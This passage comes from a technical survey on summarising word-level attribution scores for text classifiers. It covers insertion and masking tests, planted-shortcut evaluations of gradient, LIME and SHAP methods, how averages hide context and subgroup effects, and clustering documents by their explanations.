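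A test that inserts words avoids the dependence on word frequency, because every word goes into the same number of documents. Ebert and colleagues tested their BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments in this way. They inserted each term $t$ from a list $T$ at a random position in $m=10{,}000$ non-toxic comments and calculated the average change in the probability of "toxic":

$$\text{change}(T)=\frac{1}{m|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[f(d_i+t)-f(d_i)\bigr]$$

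Here $d_i+t$ is comment $d_i$ with the term $t$ inserted. They compared three lists. The first came from aggregated gradient norms. They kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each toxic training comment and normalised the scores. They then averaged each token's scores over all toxic comments, including those without the token. This ranks tokens in the same order as a sum would, so common words have an advantage. The list contains the ten highest-ranked terms that occur at least 20 times.

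The second list contains the ten terms with the highest pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in toxic comments than expected by chance. The third is an existing list of 13 identity terms, such as "muslim" and "feminist". In a separate test, Ebert and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the terms in 8,858 toxic comments with BERT's mask token.

| List | Change after insertion | Change after masking | Occurrences of the terms |
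|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated attribution scores | +0.41 | −0.34 | 475 |
| Word statistics | +0.31 | −0.22 | 279 |
| Identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 | 55 |

Aggregated scores identified the most influential terms in both tests. Five of the ten terms also appear on the list from word statistics, so the other five account for the whole difference between the two lists. Since the averages differ by 0.10, those five must raise the probability by about 0.20 more, on average, than their counterparts. The five terms unique to the aggregated list include "stupid" and "idiot", while their counterparts include "nipple" and "lick".

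None of this shows that the classifier relies on shortcuts. Adding "idiot" to a harmless comment may make it toxic, so a higher probability can be correct. The low average for identity terms doesn't prove that the classifier is fair either. The standard deviation across the 13 terms is 0.08, larger than the average, so some terms have a much bigger effect than others. Ebert and colleagues also cite a comment objecting to disrespect towards gay people, to which the classifier assigns a 0.85 probability of being toxic.

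Random insertion produces ungrammatical text too. Ebert and colleagues consider this acceptable because many Wikipedia comments are already ungrammatical, but this reason would not apply to news articles.

Mor and colleagues avoided the problem by writing complete sentences, each containing one of the top ten words for a label. They appended each sentence to all documents with the opposite label, then replaced the listed word with another that should hardly affect the correct label, and compared the drops in accuracy. The table shows five of their eight sentences.

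| Appended sentence | Listed word | Drop in accuracy | Replacement | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should … others more. | support | 62% | back | 1% |
| People shouldn't fret over this … | crisis | 62% | situation | 2% |
| It is just a … item. | small | 60% | usual | 8% |
| This store contained … games. | classic | 52% | board | 0% |
| I was a bit … with this game's performance. | disappointed | 32% | unsatisfied | 2% |

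Across the eight sentences, the average drop was about 52% with the listed word and 3.5% with the replacement. The rest of each sentence stays the same, so grammar and the extra length cannot explain the difference. "Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same, so the classifier's output must depend on the particular word. The evidence is weaker for pairs such as "classic" and "board", which differ in meaning.

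The experiment uses a few handpicked sentences and doesn't show which formula is best. "Support", for example, is also among the top 20 words by root-sum. But a reviewer can repeat the test for any suspicious word in a few minutes, without computing attribution scores.

### Checking the scores with planted shortcuts

A list may do badly in these tests because of the aggregation formula or because of the attribution scores, whose systematic errors averaging does not remove. The scores are difficult to check because nobody knows in advance which words a neural network relies on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls evaluating them an open problem, since the available tests make different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

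Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around the difficulty by planting shortcuts of their own:

1. They chose a type of shortcut and invented special tokens that don't occur in the original data.
2. They copied some of the training examples, inserted the tokens and set each copy's label according to the shortcut. This made the dataset 20% larger.
3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original data.
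4. They tested both on new examples whose labels depended only on the shortcut.
5. They scored the tokens in these examples and counted how many of the planted tokens came out on top.

The fourth step confirms that the classifier uses the shortcut. The classifiers trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on these examples, while those trained on the original data were at chance (50%). The other words therefore did not help predict the label, so the planted tokens should get the highest scores.

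Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, the token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. For the last two types, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token alone was enough to determine it.

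The table gives precision, the share of the planted tokens found in the top one or two places, averaged over two sets of film reviews and the Wikipedia comments. Integrated gradients uses the baseline that worked best for each classifier, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
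| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it missed about half of the planted tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, reduced the precision to at most 0.46. Integrated gradients ranked the single planted token first in 29% of short film reviews with an all-zero baseline, and in 71% with the mask token as the baseline.

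LIME's results depended on what replaced the deleted words. On short film reviews with the token in context, its precision for BERT was 0.88 when the replacement was the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it was the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, appears while BERT is being trained on the classification task. This fits the view that a classifier's output on altered text is informative only if its training included such text.

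Low precision in single documents doesn't necessarily make a ranked list inaccurate. A planted token that comes first in 29% of the reviews could still have a higher average than any ordinary word, and Bastings and colleagues didn't test averages. Ebert and colleagues provide some evidence, having grouped documents by their highest-scoring tokens. With integrated gradients, one group still contained 85% of the examples with planted shortcuts. But the purest group of real film reviews contained only 16% of those with numerical ratings, compared with 50% when they used gradient norms. Errors in the scores therefore affected the grouping more when the shortcut was natural and subtler.

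Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut, actors' names, in film reviews used to train GPT-2. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average when a test review contained the actor associated with the opposite label.

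Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores of a planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, which matches the earlier results for BERT. A new method traces the influence of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. It separated the scores about as reliably as LIME, with a wider gap between them, and needs one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. They didn't test gradient norms, the best method for BERT, on their data.

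*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 100 pairs of texts that differed by one known edit, applying it to features inside a language model instead of words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features affected by an edit when the edit inserted content, but only 0.52 when it removed content.

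In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, ten times each and recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest in every test sequence. If the methods' errors were random, all tokens and positions would come first about equally often.

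Kamp and colleagues pooled thousands of explanations and found that some punctuation marks came first far more often than others, although none had any connection to the labels. They measured the deviation from equal frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences in which no punctuation mark was repeated, the plain gradient method deviated by 0.34 with BERT and 0.56 with ModernBERT, while integrated gradients deviated by 0.07 and 0.18. Pooling the explanations exposed this bias instead of cancelling it.

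Deletion tests didn't reveal the bias, because removing the highest-scoring token, or everything except that token, barely changed the predicted probability for any method. The most biased method therefore looked no worse than the others. Kamp and colleagues conclude that such measures can't detect this kind of bias in a classifier that has failed to learn its task. It is unclear how much the bias affects word lists from a successful classifier, because real cues may outweigh it. A reviewer could get some indication by training a second copy of the classifier on shuffled labels and building a list from its scores. Words that rank high on both lists may do so because of the attribution method.

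## What an average hides about labels, contexts and subgroups

A ranked list replaces thousands of attribution scores with one number per word, so it can mislead even when every score is accurate. In the invented example, "not" scores −0.6 in 50 reviews with "not good" and +0.6 in 50 reviews with "not bad". Its signed mean is 0, which doesn't match its score in any of the 100 reviews. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that averaging assumes a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs.

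### How the dataset shapes the mean

Suppose the occurrences of a word fall into subgroups, for example by topic or by the word that comes next. If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the occurrences and has a mean score of $\mu_g$, the word's overall mean is

$$\mu=\sum_g \pi_g\,\mu_g$$

The subgroup means describe the classifier, but the average weights them by each subgroup's share of the dataset. For "not", the average is 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. If "not good" made up 80% of the uses in a new set of reviews, the average would be 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.36, and "not" would look clearly negative even though the classifier hadn't changed.

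The absolute mean of "not" stays at 0.6 in both datasets only because the two effects are equally large. The word "orbit" scores 0.5 in posts about space and 0.01 in other posts, so its absolute mean is 0.13 if a quarter of the posts are about space and 0.38 if three quarters are.

This matters when a reviewer compares lists from before and after retraining. The simplest solution is to score the same documents both times. If that isn't possible, the change in a word's mean splits into two parts, with primes marking the later values:

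$$\mu'-\mu=\sum_g(\pi'_g-\pi_g)\,\mu_g+\sum_g\pi'_g\,(\mu'_g-\mu_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of documents, and the second is the effect of changes in how the classifier scores the word within each subgroup. In the example with 80% "not good", the first sum is −0.36 and the second is 0.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, splits in a similar way. If $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance within subgroup $g$, then

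$$\sigma^2=\sum_g\pi_g\,\sigma_g^2+\sum_g\pi_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the variance within subgroups and the second is the variance between them. The scores for "not" in the original dataset have a variance of 0.36. Grouping them by the next word puts all of this variance between the subgroups, so the next word fully explains why the scores differ. Grouping them by review date would leave all of it within the subgroups if every date had the same mix of phrases.

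Researchers who work with tabular data call this problem aggregation bias. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals, where the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. A single average curve hides this difference. The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Herbinger and colleagues warn that averaging can also hide a bias the model learned from its training data, even though individual explanations could reveal it. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) still lists aggregation bias as a known problem of such averages.

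Real language models also reverse a word's sentiment depending on its context. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tracked a measure of sentiment through the layers of GPT-2. In negated contexts, words such as "fail" and "doubt" changed from negative to positive after a few layers. The experiment measured the model's internal activity, not attribution scores, so it doesn't show how often scores cancel when they are averaged for a word list.

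### Cancellation, missing signs and the predicted label

A signed mean of 0 can come from large effects that cancel, as with "not", or from almost no effect, as with "the".

Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but loses the direction. The absolute mean of "not" is 0.6, the same as for a word that always scores +0.6 or one that always scores −0.6. A reviewer who sees only the 0.6 can't tell which label the word supports, or whether it always supports the same one.

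*Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2023) builds a word list from SHAP explanations of a RoBERTa classifier for financial headlines. For each word, the list separates the occurrences that pushed towards "positive" from those that pushed towards "negative", and gives the count, mean, sum, maximum and minimum for each group. However, the procedure deletes stop words, which usually include "not".

Scoring towards the predicted label, as XMD does, creates a different problem. Let $q$ be the share of a word's documents that the classifier labels positive. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the word's mean scores towards "positive" in the documents labelled positive and negative. XMD's average is then

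$$I(w)=q\,\mu_+-(1-q)\,\mu_-$$

This is why "not" gets 0.6, although its direction flips between the two phrases, and "excellent" gets only 0.25, although it scores +0.5 every time. If other words led the classifier to label half of the reviews containing "excellent" as negative, the average for "excellent" would fall to 0.

XMD's average correctly measures how strongly a word supports whichever label the classifier predicts. A reviewer who takes it to show which label the word itself favors will wrongly conclude that "not" has a consistent meaning for the classifier and that "excellent" is a weak cue.

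The minus sign in the formula is correct only if a word's score towards "negative" is the exact opposite of its score towards "positive". This is true when the attribution method gives signed scores, such as Shapley values, for the probabilities of two labels, because those probabilities add up to 1. It may not be true for the two raw scores behind the probabilities, because a word can raise both. Kennedy and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring words on the difference between the raw scores, which changes sign when the labels are swapped.

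### More than two labels

With more than two labels, changing the target label does more than flip the sign of each attribution. The SHAP documentation page *Emotion classification multiclass example* explains a BERT classifier with six labels. In one of the example sentences, the writer says they didn't feel humiliated. The table shows how three tokens from that sentence scored towards each label.

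| Token | Sadness | Joy | Anger | Surprise | Fear | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humiliated | +0.855 | −0.395 | −0.199 | −0.105 | −0.080 | −0.076 |
| feel | −0.004 | +0.178 | −0.130 | −0.021 | −0.022 | −0.001 |
| didn | +0.009 | −0.004 | +0.028 | −0.023 | +0.004 | −0.014 |

The classifier gives "sadness" a probability of 0.996, and the negation hardly affects the result. Each row adds up to 0, but no column is the negative of another. A reviewer who knows only that "humiliated" scores +0.855 towards "sadness" can't tell that it counts against "joy" about five times as much as against "love".

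"Feel" also shows that scoring towards the predicted label can miss a consistent effect. The word occurs in another sentence on the same page, which the classifier labels "anger". In both sentences "feel" pushes towards "joy", with scores of +0.178 and +0.109, but the classifier predicts a different label. Its scores towards the predicted labels are −0.004 and +0.005, which average to almost zero. Two sentences don't establish how the classifier behaves in general, but a list based on thousands of sentences could hide a consistent effect in the same way.

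### Combinations, order, position and length

A separate line for each word can't show a rule that depends on two words together. Ebert and colleagues planted such a rule in a set of film-review sentences. They left 75% of the original sentences unchanged and inserted one of three special terms, COMMON, CLASS_0 or CLASS_1, into the other 25% without changing the label. They then added copies of another 25% with two terms inserted. A sentence with COMMON and CLASS_0 was labelled negative, and one with COMMON and CLASS_1 was labelled positive, regardless of its other words. BERT learned the rule and correctly classified every test sentence that contained either pair.

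To see what a word list would show, suppose the terms are evenly distributed and the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.5 unless a pair is present. About 60% of the occurrences of CLASS_0 are then in a pair. In these cases, the two terms together lower the probability from 0.5 to 0, so each has a Shapley value of −0.25.

| Term | Score towards "positive" in a pair | Score alone | Signed mean |
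|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS_0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |
| CLASS_1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.15 |
| COMMON | −0.25 or +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The list contains two weak cues and a term that seems irrelevant. CLASS_0 would have the same mean if it always lowered the probability by 0.15, with or without COMMON. Nothing in the list suggests a rule that decides the label whenever it applies.

Averaging word attributions discards word order. In the ordered-pair shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. Both tokens occur in every such example, so under the same simplified assumptions each has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 0.25. Splitting the scores by label doesn't distinguish the two tokens either. Ratings in real film reviews are similar. Bastings and colleagues note that "3" alone is no sign of a negative review, and that the words of "3 out of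 10" don't predict the label if they are far apart or in a different order.

One remedy is to give pairs of words their own scores. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced SHAP interaction values, which split each feature's score into its own effect and its shares in the effects of pairs. In the toy sentence "The film was not bad", the two words together raise the probability by 0.70 more than the sum of their separate effects. Each word gets half of this:

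| Word | Own effect | Share in the pair | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.10 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| bad | −0.40 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

In "The film was bad", the Shapley value of "bad" is −0.40, which equals its own effect. The values for the two occurrences of "bad" therefore differ only because of the pair. The plain average of −0.05 and −0.40 is −0.225, which mixes the two effects.

The obstacle is the number of pairs, which is about 50 million for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact method, but it works only for models built from decision trees. For a medical dataset of 10,745 patient visits, they estimated that methods that work on any model would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary scores and more than three years for interaction values.

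The way a word combines with another can even make all of its scores zero. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.55 probability of being positive if it contains "hardly dull", 0.35 if it contains only "dull", 0.30 if it contains only "hardly" and 0.50 if it contains neither. In a review with "hardly dull", adding "hardly" first lowers the probability by 0.20 and adding it second raises the probability by 0.20, so the two changes average to a Shapley value of 0. If the dataset contains "hardly" only in this phrase, the word's signed mean and absolute mean are both 0, yet deleting it would change the classifier's prediction for each of these reviews from positive to negative.

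*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a numerical example of the same effect, in which a model clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every point in the data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as "hardly" without "dull", and the model's output on those combinations can cancel the real effect.

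Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, then calculate and average the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. They proved that a small absolute mean then justifies ignoring the feature. For text, the equivalent would be scoring random combinations of words. This would reveal the influence of "hardly", but the scores would also depend on how the classifier handles nonsense.

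Position and length are even harder to see in a word list. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregated scores can't show patterns that depend on either. If a word matters only in the opening sentence, its average also includes its occurrences everywhere else, although someone who suspects this can group the scores by position. Length is a property of the whole review, not of any word in it. If a classifier raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 for a 200-word review just because it is long, and the attribution is split equally among the words, each gets 0.001. Comparing predictions for long and short reviews would show the effect of length more clearly than the scores do.

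### Alternatives to the absolute mean

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined how much the choice of summary matters on two tables of data. A model trained on the first, from the 1994 US census, predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. A model trained on the second, from a long-running health study, predicted a person's risk of dying. Okeson and colleagues calculated SHAP values for all the training data and ranked the features by four statistics:

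- the absolute mean, which is the SHAP software's default
- the range, from the lowest score to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores

Age ranked first by absolute mean in both models. Further down, the rankings differed. Capital loss, for example, ranked eighth by absolute mean in the income model but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. A developer who saw only the default ranking would have little reason to check whether those values were errors.

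In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range. The white cell count therefore seems to matter for a substantial group of people, while the large range for the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

Capital gain had the third-highest absolute mean in the income model, 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Okeson and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages. They add that an average can hide harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients.

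The same problem occurs in text, where "orbit", like capital gain, gets most of its average from a minority of the examples. But the range of scores is harder to interpret for words than for table columns. A column such as age has a different value for each person, and an influential column usually has a wide range of scores because its effect changes with the value. A word in a list has only one value, "present". "Excellent" scores +0.5 in all 40 reviews, so its range is 0, the same as for a word with no effect. The range can therefore supplement a word's mean score but can't replace it.

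The range also tends to grow with the number of occurrences, since each occurrence is another chance for an extreme sampling error. The typical range avoids this but ignores small subgroups. Suppose a group name scores +0.6 towards "hate" in 3% of the posts that contain it and +0.02 in the rest. Its mean is about 0.04 and its typical range is 0, so neither would reveal the high scores, but the full range of 0.58 would.

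Counting how often a word is in the top three favours words from short documents. A randomly chosen word has a 60% chance of being in the top three in a five-word post, but only a 1.5% chance in a 200-word review. Okeson and colleagues caution that their datasets had few features and that their findings might change with many more, as in a vocabulary of thousands of words.

### Individual and averaged scores inside GPT-2

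In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared individual and averaged SHAP scores with the effects of changing a model. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of words. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrote the activity in one layer as 32,768 features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. Two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, then predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features.

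Each feature had a SHAP score for every sentence and a signed mean over 2,000 sentences. In 100 of the sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features one at a time and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between the scores and these changes for features that were active in the sentence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

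| Classifier | What the scores should predict | Individual scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Effect with its sign | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Linear | Size of the effect | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Neural network | Effect with its sign | +0.09 | −0.44 |
| Neural network | Size of the effect | +0.08 | +0.37 |

Individual scores predicted the signed effects better than the averages did in about nine out of ten sentences, but their predictions were still poor. The averages were clearly better at predicting the size of the effect for the neural network, while the difference for the linear classifier was not statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction but may preserve information about which features consistently matter.

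For the linear classifier, how the scores are defined probably explains much of this. A feature's SHAP score is its weight in the classifier multiplied by the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in 100 background sentences. Over many sentences from the same source, these differences average nearly zero, so the mean score is also close to zero, whatever the weight. Its sign then depends largely on which background sentences were sampled.

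Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they strengthened features instead of switching them off, the linear classifier's weights correlated with the signed effects at 0.41, while the averaged SHAP scores correlated at −0.05. The classifier contained information about direction that the averages lacked.

Word lists usually avoid this kind of cancellation, because they average only over documents that contain the word and compare its presence with its absence. The experiment also covered only one small model, one layer and one task, so it is weak evidence about how much direction a word list loses.

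### Statistics to print beside the mean

A summary has to leave things out, but individual scores can give an overall view without being averaged. Lundberg and colleagues plot every score as a dot in a row for its feature, which shows the size, direction and frequency of the feature's effects, including rare large ones. This works well for the 79 features of their mortality model, but Okeson and colleagues consider it too much work to compare such plots for hundreds or thousands of features.

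For a large vocabulary, then, a ranking is a reasonable way to decide which words to examine. The trouble is that "not" and "the" have the same signed mean, so nothing prompts the reader to examine "not". A few extra columns solve this at almost no cost in computation, because the program has already calculated all the scores. They do take longer to read, which worried developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed. For the invented example, with all scores measured towards "positive", the columns would be:

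| Word | Count | Signed mean | Standard deviation | Scores above 0 | Mean in reviews predicted positive | Mean in reviews predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 50% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| excellent | 40 | +0.50 | 0 | 100% | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| the | 3,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| lavender | 1 | +0.70 | – | 100% | +0.70 | – |

The count doesn't restore any lost information about direction, but it shows how much evidence the other columns rest on.

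The standard deviation reveals cancellation. It is 0.60 for "not" and 0.01 for "the". *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure for tabular data and describes it as the typical deviation of an individual effect from the average. The software package *Effector* (2024) reports such a score with each average curve and uses it to decide whether to split the data into subgroups. For the group name that scores high in 3% of posts, the standard deviation is about 0.10, more than twice the mean. A large standard deviation shows that the effect varies, but not what it varies with.

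The share of scores above 0 restores the direction that an absolute mean leaves out. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated a close relative, the share of examples whose score has the more common sign. Both measures ignore size. If a word scores +0.01 in 90 documents and −0.6 in ten, 90% of its scores are positive, although nearly all of its influence is negative. The signed and absolute means together give a share that takes size into account:

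$$\text{positive share of total influence}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{signed mean}}{\text{absolute mean}}\right)$$

For this word, the signed mean is −0.051 and the absolute mean is 0.069, so the share is 13%.

Separate means for each predicted label, all measured towards the same target, avoid the confusion that XMD's rule causes. "Excellent" has +0.50 in both columns, so its low value of 0.25 under XMD's rule must come from reviews in which other words outweighed it. The opposite values for "not" are harder to interpret, because the word helps determine the predicted label. In this case the next word changes the effect of "not", and the opposite values don't prove that the label or the topic of the review does. With six labels, a complete set would contain 36 means per word, one for each combination of predicted label and target.

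No column shows the effect of "hardly", whose scores are all zero, or of two tokens whose order decides the label. A reviewer has to delete or rearrange the words and rerun the classifier to find those effects.

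## Explanations for classes, clusters and contexts

A large standard deviation around a word's mean attribution score shows that the word's effect varies across documents, but not which documents differ. A subgroup explanation averages attribution scores over only some of the documents, such as those with the same predicted label. Its usefulness depends largely on who or what chooses the groups.

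| Groups | Who or what chooses them | What the reviewer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the same predicted label | The classifier | Nothing |
| Documents that contain a certain word | The reviewer | The word |
| Clusters of documents with similar explanations | A clustering program | Usually the number of clusters |
| The nearest neighbours of one document | A search program | The document |
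| Passages with the same purpose, such as naming a destination | A separate language model | A list of purposes |
| Documents that pass a written test | A person or a language model | The test, or nothing |

### Separate lists for each predicted label

The simplest way to group texts is by the class the classifier predicts. Rönnqvist and colleagues did this to make a keyword list for each class of web text. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) also averages each word's scores within a class. It then clusters the words by meaning and keeps as keywords only the clusters close in meaning to the class name.

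Separate lists for each class prevent some cancellation, as with "not" in the invented example, but each list still mixes correct predictions with errors. A hate-speech classifier's list for "hate" combines real hate speech with news articles flagged by mistake, and a group name could have a high average because of either. The 2024 method uses only correct predictions, which avoids this mixture but leaves out the false alarms.

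Each list also mixes different reasons for the same prediction. A classifier might call one film review negative because it contains "terrible" and another because it ends with "3 out of 10". Separating these reasons requires grouping the texts within a class.

### Clustering documents by their explanations

Ebert and colleagues let a program find such groups. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Score every token in each document with the gradient norm.
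2. Turn the scores into a vector with one entry for each item in BERT's vocabulary. If a token occurs several times, keep its largest score. Tokens that don't occur get 0.
3. Keep the five highest entries and set the rest to 0.
4. Normalise the vector to length 1.
5. Sort the vectors into a chosen number of clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each document to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats both steps until little changes.
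6. Average the vectors in each cluster and list the tokens with the highest averages.

For vectors $r$ and $s$ of length 1, the squared distance is

$$\lVert r-s\rVert^2=2-2\,r\cdot s$$

Suppose one review has the entries 0.8 for "3" and 0.6 for "10", and another has 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, so they will probably be in the same cluster. Two reviews that share none of their top five tokens have a squared distance of 2, so a review dominated by "terrible" is as far from one dominated by "horrible" as from one dominated by "3". Ebert and colleagues also tried multiplying the vectors by BERT's word embeddings, so that words with similar embeddings bring documents closer together.

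The first test used the planted rule in which COMMON and CLASS_0 together make a sentence negative. Ebert and colleagues divided the test sentences that BERT had labelled negative into three clusters. One cluster consisted of exactly the 227 sentences that contained both terms.

The second test used real data, a sample of 2,500 film reviews that BERT had labelled negative. The table shows the five clusters.

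| Share of reviews | Top terms |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

The last cluster consists almost entirely of reviews with numerical ratings. It would be easy to miss in a single list for all reviews predicted negative. If a token were in the top five only in this cluster, its average over all 2,500 reviews would be 5% of its average in the cluster. Reviews predicted positive showed the same pattern with ratings from 7 to 10.

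The other four clusters are less informative. Their lists overlap heavily and may differ mainly in which negative word scored highest, as expected when the vectors represent "terrible" and "horrible" as unrelated.

Ebert and colleagues compared their vectors with three that don't use attribution scores. In the next table, precision is the share of a cluster's documents that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of documents containing the pattern that are in the cluster. The values are for the cluster with the highest precision.

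| Vectors based on | Planted pair, precision / recall | Numerical ratings, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top five attribution scores | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.50 |
| Top five scores and word embeddings | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.53 |
| BERT's summary vector of the text | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.58 |
| Average word embedding | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.19 |

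Ratings occur in 245 of the 2,500 reviews (9.8%), so a precision of 0.12 is hardly better than choosing reviews at random. BERT's summary vector worked for the planted pair but not for the ratings, which suggests that success with an artificial rule doesn't guarantee success with a natural one. Pointwise mutual information failed on the ratings because a token such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews.

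The ratings were a known shortcut, though, which other researchers had already found by reading reviews. Choosing the cluster with the highest precision also requires knowing which reviews contain the pattern. Someone who doesn't know has to notice that a list of numbers looks odd among lists of insults, and a less conspicuous shortcut would be harder to spot.

The same vectors can show how a classifier treats a word of the reviewer's choice in different contexts. Ebert and colleagues plotted all 487 test comments in the Wikipedia data that mention "gay" using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. Some groups on the map consisted of non-toxic comments whose top five tokens included "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" as well as "gay". Comments that discuss sexual orientation in such neutral terms were mostly non-toxic. Ebert and colleagues conclude that a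 developer who wants to add non-toxic training examples with "gay" should choose other contexts, because the classifier already handles these.

Ebert and colleagues found a template using a map of 10,000 comments. They looked up the neighbours of a comment in the middle of a dense group, and all of them consisted of the phrase "redirect talk:" and a page title. These comments were generated by a program, make up almost 1% of the training data, and are of little use for learning or testing what makes a comment toxic. Pointwise mutual information doesn't link "redirect" or "talk" to the non-toxic label, and BERT's summary vectors don't group these comments together.

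Researchers have since applied the idea to the inner workings of language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores the connections inside a model for each example, keeps the strongest, and clusters the examples by those connections.

### The nearest neighbours of a puzzling error

A reviewer can also start from one document and look for others with similar explanations. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 comments that the toxicity classifier had misclassified. They considered 28 of these errors surprising, meaning that the text alone didn't explain the prediction. For each one, they retrieved the five most similar training comments with the label the classifier had wrongly predicted.

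The classifier labelled one harmless comment, which ended in the stray letters "ck", as toxic. Its neighbours were toxic comments whose writers had split swear words with spaces or punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. Another comment, "dogs pee more than they poo", had toxic neighbours in which "pee" was part of a threat or an insult.

The neighbours suggested a reason for 22 of the 28 errors, compared with 20 using pointwise mutual information, 9 using average word embeddings and 6 using BERT's summary vector. Ebert and colleagues caution that judging what is surprising, or what is a good reason, is subjective, and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant. Keeping only the top five tokens helped here because the many low-scoring tokens would otherwise affect which comments count as similar. In the clustering experiments, using all the tokens gave nearly the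 same results.

The search finds comments that share high-scoring tokens with the error, but it doesn't establish that the classifier learned the mistake from those comments, so the reasons remain hypotheses. For "ck", a reviewer could check part of the explanation by deleting the letters and rerunning the classifier.

### Lists for each dialogue act

Clusters have no names, so someone has to work out what the documents in each have in common. The alternative is to define the groups before looking at the scores. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* does this for a classifier that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a customer's messages to a travel or hotel service. It groups text by dialogue act, which is the purpose of a passage in the conversation, such as giving the number of travellers.

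The system prepares its lists in advance from the training data:

1. A separate model identifies the dialogue acts in each message.
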